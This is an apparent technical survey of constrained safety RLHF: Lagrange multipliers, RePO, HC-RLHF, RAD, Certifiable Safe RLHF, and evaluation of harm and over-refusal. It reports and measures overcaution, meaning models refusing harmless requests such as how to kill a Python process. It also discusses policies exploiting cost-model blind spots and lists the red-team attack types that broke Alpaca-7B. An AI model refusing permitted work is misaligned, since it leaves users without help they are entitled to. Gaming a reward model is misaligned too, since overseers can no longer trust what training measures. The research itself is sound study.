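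Working at inference requires extra computation on every request. For example, plain resampling, a simple way to approximate π_λ, might generate 16 responses to the user's prompt, score each for reward and cost, and pick one at random using the weights w_i. Each request then requires 16 generations and 32 scores instead of a single generation. If none of the 16 responses is safe, no value of λ will help. Anyone who can download the model can leave out the reweighting, so this approach suits a hosted service better than an open model.

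### When to compute λ and when to adapt it

Computing λ in advance works best when the reference model already produces the responses that the limit requires at least once in every few dozen attempts. It is also better for comparing thresholds, because one set of scored samples gives a λ for each threshold. The estimate of λ will be unreliable if τ is close to the average cost of the lowest-cost sampled response to each prompt. It may also be unreliable if the effective number of responses is near one on most prompts.

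Adapting λ during training makes more sense when safe responses are rare at first, because the policy can gradually learn to produce them. It also suits runs where the prompts change or repeated labelling changes the cost model, since a λ computed at the start would soon be out of date. These advantages depend on reliable cost estimates and a stable update rule.

A developer can also start an adaptive run at the computed λ, which avoids most of λ's early climb and the overshoot that often follows. Han's fixed weight came from an earlier adaptive run, which suggests that a developer could instead find λ adaptively and then hold it constant.

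A developer who transfers λ between methods, in either direction, has to make sure their KL penalties match. For Safe RLHF's split penalty, the developer should replace β in the weights w_i with the effective coefficient, β(1 + λ)/2, and search again for the λ at which predicted cost equals τ. The developer should do a similar check for GRPO's scaling.

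## Constraints stricter than an average

λ enforces a limit on average cost, whether a developer adapts it during training or computes it beforehand. A policy can meet that limit while giving a few very harmful responses. Researchers have proposed several stricter constraints, although some still limit an average.

### How safe responses offset a harmful one

Suppose a policy refuses nine dangerous requests, each with a cost of −5, and answers a tenth request with full instructions for making a poison, with a cost of +15. The average cost is −3, so the policy meets the threshold that Dai and colleagues used in their last two rounds. If the refusals were slightly firmer and had a cost of −6 each, the tenth response could have a cost as high as +24 and the policy would still meet the threshold.

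Those firmer refusals add almost no safety. On Safe RLHF's scale, a cost of −5 means roughly a 0.7% chance that an annotator would call the response harmful, and a cost of −6 means about a 0.2% chance.

The penalty λc still applies to the poison instructions. But once the nine refusals have brought the average down to the limit, λ stops rising, even if the reward for the instructions still outweighs their penalty.

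The problem is worst when harms are rare and grave. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for help with a mass-casualty weapon. If the policy stops refusing these prompts and gives answers with a cost of +15, the average cost rises by only 0.02. That is much smaller than the sampling error of a 128-response batch, which was about 0.35 in the earlier example. Moreover, 88% of such batches would contain no weapon prompt, so the multiplier can't respond to the failure.

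Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They ran Safe RLHF on prompts for which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses had positive costs. Training barely reduced the number of unsafe responses. Across their test runs of Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe in the last training steps.

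### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues replace the cost of each response with its excess over zero. Their method, RePO, has this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·E[max(c(x, y), 0)]

In the ten-prompt example, the average excess is 15/10 = 1.5. The refusals contribute nothing, however firm they are. The average excess can reach zero only if the policy never gives a response with a positive cost, so driving it to zero limits the cost of every response to every prompt.

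The average excess can't go below zero, so no policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The usual theory of multipliers assumes that some policy does. Peng and colleagues therefore treat λ as a growing penalty:

λ_new = min(λ + α·(average excess in the batch), λ_max)

This λ never falls, so it cannot oscillate, but the final strength of the penalty depends on the cap and the length of training. With the Alpaca-7B settings (a step size of 0.1 and a range of 1 to 15), an average excess of 1 would raise λ from its lowest value to its cap in 140 updates.

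RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost when it updates the policy. Safe responses get only the reward term, while unsafe ones get (reward term − λ × cost term) / (1 + λ). As with a rate limit in the three-response example, a refusal has no advantage over a safe answer, but RePO still treats a cost of +15 as worse than a cost of +2.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models. The first three columns of results come from the reward and cost models used in training, applied to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. GPT-4o judged safety on a different set of about 500 mostly hostile prompts, and counted a response as safe if it scored above 5 out of 10.

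| Starting model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

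The Safe RLHF rows show that a low average cost does not guarantee a low cost for every response. On Alpaca-7B, the average cost was 12.5 points below zero, yet more than 9% of responses had positive costs. RePO reduced that share to about 4% and raised the reward slightly.

The two methods differed in more than rectification, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone. Their Alpaca-7B baseline was a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released. In the Llama runs, RePO's policy learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and RePO multiplied the reward term by 0.05, which gives cost much more weight. Both scorers show a large improvement in safety, but some of it may come from these other differences.

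### High-confidence RLHF

The average measured on a finite sample can be lower than the true average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, a method that keeps some prompts out of training and uses them for a final test.

The trained policy answers the m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The test then computes an upper bound on the true average:

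upper bound = sample average + t·s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a large sample, t is about 1.28 when the developer accepts a 10% risk of error, written δ = 0.1. With 4,000 prompts and s = 10, the bound is 0.20 above the sample average, so for τ = 0 a policy passes only if its sample average is about −0.20 or lower.

If the policy fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the starting model. The theory counts this outcome as safe by definition, although the starting model may well be harmful. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero at every threshold. For a negative τ, the developer should compare it with τ.)

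To make a pass likely, the training constraint includes a safety margin:

sample average + K·s ≤ τ, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m

B is the batch size. If B is 128, the number of responses generated at each step across four graphics cards, K is about 0.5. With s = 10, the training target is therefore an average about 5 points below τ, while the final test requires only 0.20.

Under the theorem, the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. When δ is 0.1, more than 10% of the returned policies can still exceed τ. If 100 candidates all slightly exceed it, up to ten will pass on average, and every one that passes will be over the limit. Retrying also weakens the guarantee. If five such candidates each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 41%.

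The guarantee has several other conditions:

- **The prompts are independent and stay the same after release.** Chittepu and colleagues note that new attacks or changes in users' wording can weaken the guarantee.
- **The sample average follows a normal distribution.** This is a reasonable approximation for large samples, but less so when harm is very rare. A prompt type that occurs once in 10,000 is missing from 67% of samples of 4,000. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption but needs a known range of costs. With a range of 40 points, it would add 0.68 instead of 0.20.
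- **The average measures the harm that matters.** More data would make the test more certain that the ten-prompt policy meets its limit, without revealing that the policy gives poison instructions.
- **The cost model has a meaningful zero.** Chittepu and colleagues train theirs on rankings alone, without Safe RLHF's sign terms, so the certified limit of τ = 0 has no fixed meaning.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, no returned policy broke the limit. This is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials didn't show how well the test rejects bad policies. In another experiment, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed two of them, −9 and −12. Each setting had one run, and the large training margin could explain the result.

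GPT-4o-mini compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. With Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF won 55 and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. HC-RLHF also used REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than Safe RLHF's usual PPO, and this may have contributed to the results. A fairer test would give Safe RLHF a threshold about 5 points lower and use the same algorithm for both methods.

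### Limits on the whole cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, which compares all of a policy's costs with those of the reference model. This could help because two policies with the same average cost can differ in their worst responses. Suppose a steady policy and an uneven policy each give ten responses. The steady policy has five costs of −4 and five of −2, while the uneven policy has nine of −5 and one of +15. Both average −3, but the worst tenth of responses has a cost of −2 for the steady policy and +15 for the uneven one.

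First-order stochastic dominance compares policies after sorting each one's costs from lowest to highest. A policy satisfies it if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any rank. Suppose the reference model has nine costs of 0 and one of +5. The steady policy has a lower cost at every rank, so it meets the condition. The uneven policy fails because its highest cost is 10 points above the reference model's, although its other nine are lower.

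RAD doesn't enforce dominance directly. Its constraint adds up the improvements at each rank, ignores any deterioration, and requires the average improvement to reach a margin κ:

| Policy | Average cost | Worst tenth | Average improvement | Average deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 5 | – | – |
| Steady | −3 | −2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Uneven | −3 | 15 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

With κ = 4, the constraint accepts the uneven policy and rejects the steady one, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do. The unweighted version is looser than an average limit with the same margin. Chittepu and colleagues prove that improvement minus deterioration equals the fall in average cost, so any policy that lowers the average by κ passes.

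They acknowledge that the guarantee requires the deterioration to be zero, and say it typically approaches zero near convergence. But they report only the difference between improvement and deterioration. A constraint that capped the deterioration itself would address the problem directly.

RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs, for example by counting only the worst part of the distribution, whose average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If it counts only the worst tenth, the steady policy has an improvement of 7 and the uneven one has none, so the constraint now picks the right policy. Offsetting can still happen within a wider tail, such as the worst fifth, where the uneven policy gets an improvement of 2.5 even though its average cost is 5, twice the reference model's.

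During training, RAD estimates the cost at each rank from sampled responses. To give the comparison a usable gradient, it smooths it using optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. The multiplier adapts in the usual way.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and compared it with Safe RLHF at τ = −10. The reference model's average cost was near zero, so the margins matched. GPT-4o-mini judged harmlessness on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training. The averages cover three seeds:

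| Method | Safe, training cost model | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, unweighted | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

The unweighted version was no safer than Safe RLHF, which fits the theory. The tail-weighted versions were somewhat safer, although CVaR's advantage was small compared with the variation between seeds. The best evidence of tail control is that the CVaR policy had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF despite a higher average cost. The CVaR policy also won fewer reward comparisons, whereas exponential and power weights kept reward about the same as Safe RLHF's.

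The cost model again learned from rankings alone, so its scores can be shifted by an arbitrary amount for each prompt. These shifts cancel in a margin on the average, but not when RAD sorts costs from different prompts together. The worst tenth may therefore contain responses to prompts with inflated scores instead of the most harmful responses.

In July 2026, some of the same researchers returned to an average limit in LARA. Chittepu and colleagues claim only that LARA provides the same soft constraint as Safe RLHF.

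### A fixed penalty on excess cost

The fixed penalty that Pandit and colleagues use in Certifiable Safe RLHF applies only while average cost exceeds the limit:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ·max(E[c(x, y)] − τ, 0)

Pandit and colleagues also add the usual KL penalty. Their formula resembles RePO's, but it takes the average before applying the cut-off at zero. In the ten-prompt example with τ = −3, RePO still penalises the poison instructions, while their constraint's penalty is zero. They state that the constraint applies to the average and not to each response.

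Their theorem assumes that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. If λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by no more than ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The proof compares the two policies. Exceeding the limit by more than ε would incur a penalty above R_max, which is more than any policy could gain in reward.

That last step works only if rewards are never negative. Moving from −R_max to R_max raises the reward by 2R_max, so under the stated assumption λ must be at least 2R_max/ε. The difference matters because Pandit and colleagues use costs between 0 and 1. If rewards ran from −10 to 10, guaranteeing ε = 0.05 would require λ to be at least 400. At λ = 30, the largest value in their tests, the permitted excess would be 0.67, which is most of the cost range.

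By Lagrangian theory, if some policy stays strictly below the limit, a switched penalty works with any λ above the correct multiplier λ*. Breaking the limit then always loses more than it gains, so the best policy meets the limit exactly. The developer therefore needs only a value that is high enough. In the three-response example with τ = −2, λ* is 0.589, so a switched penalty of 1 or 100 would lead to the same policy, whereas an ordinary fixed weight of 1 pushes average cost down to −3.18.

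In practice, λ still needs tuning. Pandit and colleagues chose it by trying several values, and they list its dependence on the task as a limitation. At λ = 30, all the responses they plotted fell in the safe region, but many had low rewards.

Sampling noise is a partial explanation. When the policy is near the limit, some batches appear to exceed it by chance and trigger the full penalty. If λ* is 2 and λ is 30, the penalty only has to be active in about one batch in fifteen to balance the reward. The policy would then settle about 1.5 standard errors below the limit. Large policy steps in the batches that trigger the penalty could lower reward further.

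To separate the effects of the penalty and the new cost model, Pandit and colleagues trained policies with each combination, and people judged the responses:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Adaptive λ | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Replacement | Adaptive λ | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Replacement | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

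The fixed penalty helped by 6 points with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. The larger gain may be partly due to a poorly tuned baseline. Safe RLHF's multiplier settings were designed for costs that vary by many points. With costs between 0 and 1, the same settings raise λ far more slowly, and each unit of λ has less effect. The paper describes a policy-training setup that otherwise follows Safe RLHF and mentions no retuning of the multiplier.

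In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred the full method to Safe RLHF by 677 to 455 on harmlessness and by 602 to 503 on helpfulness. With ties split evenly, the win rates are 59% and 54%, a little less than the "approximately 60%" given for both in the abstract.

Pandit and colleagues also apply the penalty to individual responses after training. The model writes ten responses, and a program picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times its excess cost. If at least one of the ten meets the limit, a sufficiently large λ guarantees that the chosen response exceeds it by at most ε. People judged 76 of 80 selected responses safe, compared with 49 of 80 when the researchers applied the same selection method to the Safe RLHF policy.

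### What the guarantees cover

| Method | What it limits | Guarantee | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePO | Excess cost of every response | Zero excess in the ideal problem, none for a trained policy | Higher reward |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost | At most a δ chance of returning a policy over the limit | Higher, according to GPT-4o-mini |
| RAD, tail-weighted | Improvement in the highest costs | Lower tail cost if no part of the tail gets worse | Lower reward with CVaR, about equal with some other weights |
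| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Average cost | Excess of at most 2R_max/λ for the best policy | Slightly higher, according to people, but lower at large λ |

RePO addresses offsetting most directly, and only HC-RLHF has a guarantee that applies to an actual trained network. A developer could combine them by training on excess cost and then using held-out prompts to test whether the average excess is below a small limit. The helpfulness results come mostly from hostile or mixed prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether stricter limits cause over-refusal on ordinary requests.

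Every guarantee in the table is relative to a learned cost model. If that model gives a harmful response a cost of −2, all four methods treat it as safe. Training can then favour harms that the cost model misses. Suppose two harmful answers are equally likely under the reference model and have the same reward, but the cost model gives one +4 and the other −2. With λ = 1 and β = 1, the ordinary Lagrangian makes the missed answer about 400 times as likely as the detected one. RePO reduces the ratio to about 55 because it counts negative costs as zero.

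Human labels on held-out responses provide a check that doesn't depend on the cost model. If people find no harmful responses in a random sample of 3,000, and their labels are correct, the true rate for the same kinds of prompts is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For rare, grave harms, the developer also needs a separate sample of prompts that could cause them, because a general sample may contain too few. People should also label some responses with high rewards and negative costs, where training is most likely to have exploited a mistake in the cost model.

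## Testing whether the multiplier produces blanket refusal

A policy that declined every request would meet almost any achievable harm limit, whether the limit applies to average harm or to each response, so meeting the limit is no evidence that the policy is still useful. Less extreme failures are more common, where a policy declines some legitimate requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, because they resemble dangerous ones.

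### The case for expecting refusals

Refusing is usually the easiest way to lower cost, because a plain refusal contains almost nothing that an annotator would call harmful, while even a careful answer to a sensitive question carries some risk. As λ rises, this difference in cost gets more weight, but the reward for a useful answer stays the same.

The formula for the optimal policy shows where the balance tips. If a refusal costs less than a particular answer, the policy is more likely to refuse than to give that answer once:

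λ > [r_answer − r_refusal + β·log(π_ref(answer)/π_ref(refusal))]/(c_answer − c_refusal)

The numerator is the reward lost by refusing, plus a term for how much more often the reference model answers than refuses. The denominator is the reduction in cost from refusing. In the invented cases below, β is 0.1 and the reference model answers 999 times for every refusal, which adds 0.69 to the numerator.

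| Request and answer | Reward lost by refusing | Cost saved by refusing | λ at which refusal becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, useful safe answer | 2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Harmless request, correct cost | 6 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Harmless request, cost model mistakes the answer for harm | 6 | 6 | 1.1 |

At λ = 2, the policy would refuse the dangerous request even though a useful safe answer was available. It would also refuse the harmless request that the cost model got wrong, but would still answer the other harmless request. It would refuse all three only once λ reached about 7. If a refusal has the same cost as the answer, no value of λ makes refusing the better choice.

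Refusals can also persist after λ falls, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces. If the policy refuses some type of request 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain only refusals. Training on those groups can change how the policy words its refusals, but it can't reinforce useful answers because the groups contain none.

### The reply, and when it holds

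The multiplier λ is supposed to correct itself by falling once average cost is below the limit. The reward model, which scores useful answers above empty refusals, then has more influence on training. Dai and colleagues found that fixed weights of 5, 10 and 100 reduced harm but also reduced helpfulness. An adaptive λ can reach such values and then fall again.

If the limit binds, λ stops falling at the value that keeps the policy at the limit. The policy will answer harmless requests only if that value is below the λ at which refusing them scores better than answering. The reward model must also score empty refusals well below useful answers, and training must include enough harmless prompts for that difference to affect the policy.

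Lastly, the policy needs a way to relearn useful answers. Safe RLHF has some protection against blanket refusal because its training prompts include ones unrelated to safety, and its supervised loss trains the policy on ordinary Alpaca instructions, even those the policy would have refused.

### Four causes of over-refusal

If a policy refuses too much, the developer can test for each likely cause separately:

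| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| τ is below the cost of good safe answers | Have people choose good safe answers to the prompts in the constraint, and score them with the cost model | Their average cost is above τ |
| The cost model flags harmless requests | Score a helpful answer and a refusal for each of a set of harmless prompts with alarming words | The helpful answers have positive costs, or cost far more than the refusals |
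| Training has too few harmless prompts | Continue from a checkpoint with λ fixed and more harmless prompts | Over-refusal falls |
| λ falls too slowly | Continue from a checkpoint with λ lowered to the value where it later settled | Over-refusal falls and the policy still meets the limit |

The first two tests require no training, so they should be run before the others. In the three-response example, setting τ below the cost of the safe answer turned safe answers into refusals. Trigger-word errors in the cost model have a similar effect, which a high λ makes worse.

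A shortage of harmless prompts matters because refusals can spread from one prompt to another. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proves that this can happen in supervised fine-tuning. When the gradients for the harmful and harmless prompts overlap in the right direction, a small enough training step on harmful prompts lowers the loss for refusing a harmless prompt relative to the loss for answering it helpfully. The proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but a policy trained that way also uses the same parameters for both kinds of prompt.

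Harmless prompts in the batch push the other way. As before, they should count towards reward but not towards the average cost.

Both training tests need a control run that continues from the same checkpoint with nothing changed, since extra training could reduce refusals by itself. If refusals persist in every run, the developer should sample a few hundred responses to each refused prompt. If none is useful, lowering λ will probably not help, and the policy needs supervised examples of good answers.

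### What the published results show

Dai and colleagues' harm rate doesn't show whether Safe RLHF causes over-refusal, because it counts every refusal as safe, whether or not the refusal was necessary. They measured it on prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from open-source datasets and a tenth of the prompts from each round of adversarial testing. A policy that refused all of them would have had a lower harm rate than the final policy's 2.45%. Human judges found the final policy more helpful than Alpaca-7B, which is some evidence against blanket refusal, but that comparison doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

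Later work often relies on similar prompts, as Peng and colleagues did. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also train and test their method on a PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with about 3,000 test entries.

Direct measurements of over-refusal in Safe RLHF policies are rare. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested one such policy, Beaver-7B, among other models. They used XSTest's 250 safe prompts and OKTest, their own set of 300 harmless questions containing words such as "kill". Each model answered with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction) that stressed safety. GPT-4 then identified full and partial refusals.

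| Model | XSTest, with safety prompt | XSTest, without | OKTest, with safety prompt | OKTest, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 18.4% | 6.8% | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.8% | 4.0% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 54.4% | 38.0% | 45.7% | 22.3% |

Beaver-7B clearly doesn't refuse everything. Its refusal rates are close to those of Vicuna-7B, another open chat model, and far below Llama-2's. Without the safety prompt, the 2.8-point gap between Beaver and Vicuna on XSTest is within sampling error.

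However, these figures don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. Shi and colleagues didn't test Alpaca-7B, the model Beaver was trained from, so it is unclear whether Safe RLHF raised or lowered the refusal rate, if it changed it at all. They also didn't say which of the three training rounds produced the Beaver model they tested.

Safety training can cause over-refusal even without a multiplier. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a round of DPO raised the share of safe responses on BeaverTails from 96.0% to 97.0%, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 8.2% to 19.3%. With a more standard way of selecting the preference data, safety reached 100%, but accuracy on the over-refusal test fell as low as 51.8%.

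The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, and cautions against blaming the training method itself.

A stronger penalty can increase refusals. *TRACE* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist attacks spread over several messages, using a fixed penalty setting. The original model refused 5.5% of XSTest's safe prompts. Raising the setting from 0.01 to 0.2 increased refusals of these prompts from 12.2% to 47.5% and lowered the attacks' average success rate from 31.3% to 23.6%. More than two-thirds of the added refusals came from the last increase, from 0.1 to 0.2.

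This supports the claim that a high penalty causes refusals, but it doesn't show how an adaptive λ behaves. A fair test would compare adaptive and fixed penalties at the same harm rate. Han's comparison comes close, but it used one seed, and the difference in over-refusal was only two prompts in 100.

### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts use similar language, so the benchmark tests whether a model responds to the meaning of a request or to individual words. The prompts are handwritten and easy to inspect, but *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that they may be getting too easy for the best models.

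*OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger and focuses on requests that look unsafe but aren't. It also includes about 600 toxic prompts in ten categories, which would expose a model that avoids over-refusal by answering everything.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used both benchmarks and two others to audit 21 open models, none of which was a Beaver model. The paper's margins of error for OR-Bench imply a sample of about 80,000 harmless prompts.

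Their XSTest rates appear to be too low. Every rate in their results table corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 450, the size of the full benchmark, but only 250 of those prompts are safe. For example, Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate of 4.22% is 19 out of 450. If all 19 were refusals of safe prompts, the true rate is 7.6%. Their margins of error are based on 250 prompts, which suggests they miscalculated the rates.

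Even after correcting for this, the two benchmarks can give very different refusal rates for the same model. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but about 3% of XSTest's. Teuken-7B showed the reverse pattern, refusing 4.6% on OR-Bench and about 20% on XSTest. A developer who used only one benchmark could therefore miss serious over-refusal.

Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to judge every response. The over-refusal rates from the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but the rates of harmful compliance, meaning unsafe answers to toxic prompts, were poorly correlated (r = 0.356). On one benchmark, the two judges' results for Llama-3.1-8B were 8.61% and 8.71% for over-refusal, and 0.11% and 1.12% for harmful compliance. The judges disagreed most about responses that gave indirect help or started with a warning.

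A developer can therefore rely on an automatic judge more for refusals than for harm, as long as the definition of a refusal stays the same. Shi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it first refuses and then helps. The judge in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also counts a polite explanation that redirects the user, which a search for phrases such as "I can't" might miss. So refusal rates from different papers may not be comparable.

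The same paper shows why XSTest needs both safe and unsafe prompts. A model trained to give a fixed refusal wrongly declined 9.2% of the safe prompts but declined only 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas argue that this pattern is general because they found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across models (r = −0.032). But the result depends heavily on Airavata-7B, which had high rates of both. Without it, the correlation in their published OR-Bench rates is about −0.38, so models that over-refuse less tend to comply with more harmful requests. This relationship is too weak to predict one rate from the other. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, with 0.80% over-refusal and 0.16% harmful compliance.

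### Comparing the remedies

If the threshold is too low or the cost model is wrong, the developer should fix that first. Another option is a penalty that, like RePO's, gives refusals no advantage over safe answers. For example, Nguyen and colleagues subtract a constant from the reward of every unsafe response and leave the rewards of safe responses unchanged. Such a penalty doesn't help if the labels mark harmless answers as unsafe.

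A second multiplier, like the one Han used, can enforce a separate limit on refusals. The close agreement between judges suggests that large models can score refusals reliably, although Han's small scorer needed calibration. But his runs did not settle whether such a limit can reduce refusals in a policy that refuses too much. It may also be impossible to meet both limits at once, in which case both multipliers will keep rising.

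The 2024 method of rule-based rewards sorts prompts into those the model should answer, those it should firmly refuse, and those that call for a softer refusal. A language model checks each response against written rules for that type of prompt, and the result becomes part of the reward. An unnecessary refusal therefore lowers the reward directly, without a multiplier having to balance helpfulness and harmlessness.

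The evaluation in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) is also a good template for testing a Lagrangian method. It has 588 prompts that the model should answer, 565 that it should refuse firmly and 185 that it should refuse softly. Because this evaluation overlaps with the training signal, the researchers also measured over-refusal on XSTest and asked people to judge responses to 283 prompts that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse. The main drawback is that someone has to write the rules and classify the prompts, and misclassifying a harmless prompt would train the model to refuse it.

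In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) train SEAR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. On harmful prompts, they reward harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap of 0.3, and safety in the final answer. They expect that exploring a harmful interpretation will help the model recognise when a request also has a harmless one. They also include harmless prompts, on which they reward only helpfulness, to stop the model from collapsing into refusals.

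The first version summed the two rewards for harmful prompts and applied the total to the whole response. Answers quickly became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. The final version uses GRPO with eight responses per prompt, standardises the two rewards separately and applies each only to its own part of the response. Kim and Kumar then average the weights of four training runs, partly because competing objectives can make training oscillate.

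| Model | Combined safety and compliance score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |
| Both rewards applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| Reward for answer safety only | 0.892 |
| TARS-7B, an earlier and larger model | 0.909 |

The score combines resistance to attacks on harmful prompts with the share of harmless prompts, from XSTest and two other benchmarks, that the model answers. It is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares), which detects blanket refusal poorly. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, with perfect safety and no compliance, while a model with 70% on both would score 0.70. The distortion is small when both rates are high, but the two separate rates are more informative.

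SEAR's gains are encouraging, but the method only suits models that reason before answering, and a developer who shows users the reasoning would have to filter it. SEAR also has no harm limit. A developer could add one by putting a multiplier on the safety of the final answer, but Kim and Kumar did not test this.

### An acceptance test

The following test reports harm and over-refusal together:

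1. **Set both limits before training.** For example, allow harmful responses to at most 3% of hostile prompts and refusals of at most 5% of harmless ones.

2. **Compare three policies.** Test the starting model, a policy trained on reward alone and the finished policy on the same prompts. This shows how many refusals the harm limit added. Use the system prompt and sampling settings that users will get, since the safety prompt alone raised Beaver-7B's XSTest refusals from 6.8% to 18.4%.

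3. **Use several sets of harmless prompts.** XSTest, a sample of about 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and about 1,000 ordinary requests would be a reasonable choice. Report each set separately, and break the results down by topic. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate on the same benchmark.

4. **Put more human effort into judging harm.** One automatic judge and a small human check may be enough for refusals. For harm, use two judges from different model families and have people label the disagreements, along with a random sample of the rest.

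5. **Check that the answers are useful.** A policy can avoid refusing and still give an empty reply. People should rate a sample of its answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness.

6. **Allow for sampling error.** Thirty refusals in 1,000 prompts give a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%, which passes a 5% limit. Eight refusals in 250 give an interval of about 1.6% to 6.2%, which is inconclusive.

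7. **Require the policy to pass both limits.** Very low harm should not make up for too many refusals, or the reverse. If the policy passes on harm but fails on refusals, run the four tests for causes before loosening the harm limit.

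## What the reported helpfulness and harmlessness results show

Papers on Lagrangian methods mostly report how often a policy gives harmful responses and how often judges prefer it to another model. The best-known results, from Safe RLHF, show a large improvement after three rounds of training, but they don't show how much of it the multiplier caused.

### The three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, partly because it gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompts. The first round's prompts came mainly from public safety datasets. Training soon made the policy safe on most of these, so from the second round they added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from it.

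The successful attacks fell into four types. In some, the model refused but gave harmful details anyway. Others asked the model to play a role, argue for something harmful, or follow a format that forced a harmful answer, such as a Python program that judges officials by race.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful on the evaluation prompts, compared with 2.45% of the final policy's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models in pairs, and the researchers turned these preferences into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale:

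win rate = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Equal scores mean a 50% win rate, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

| Judge and measure | Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, helpfulness | 363.86 | 89% |
| People, harmlessness | 237.98 | 80% |
| GPT-4, helpfulness | 244.91 | 80% |
| GPT-4, harmlessness | 268.31 | 82% |

The researchers fitted the scores to comparisons among all four models, so the actual head-to-head rates may differ a little. They call the human and GPT-4 judgements almost consistent, which is fair for harmlessness. On helpfulness, however, the human scores imply odds of about 8 to 1 for the final policy, while GPT-4's imply 4 to 1.

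The fall in harm is convincing because people labelled the responses. However, the evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, and training used prompts from the same rounds. The final policy had therefore been trained on similar attacks, and a new kind of attack would probably succeed more often.

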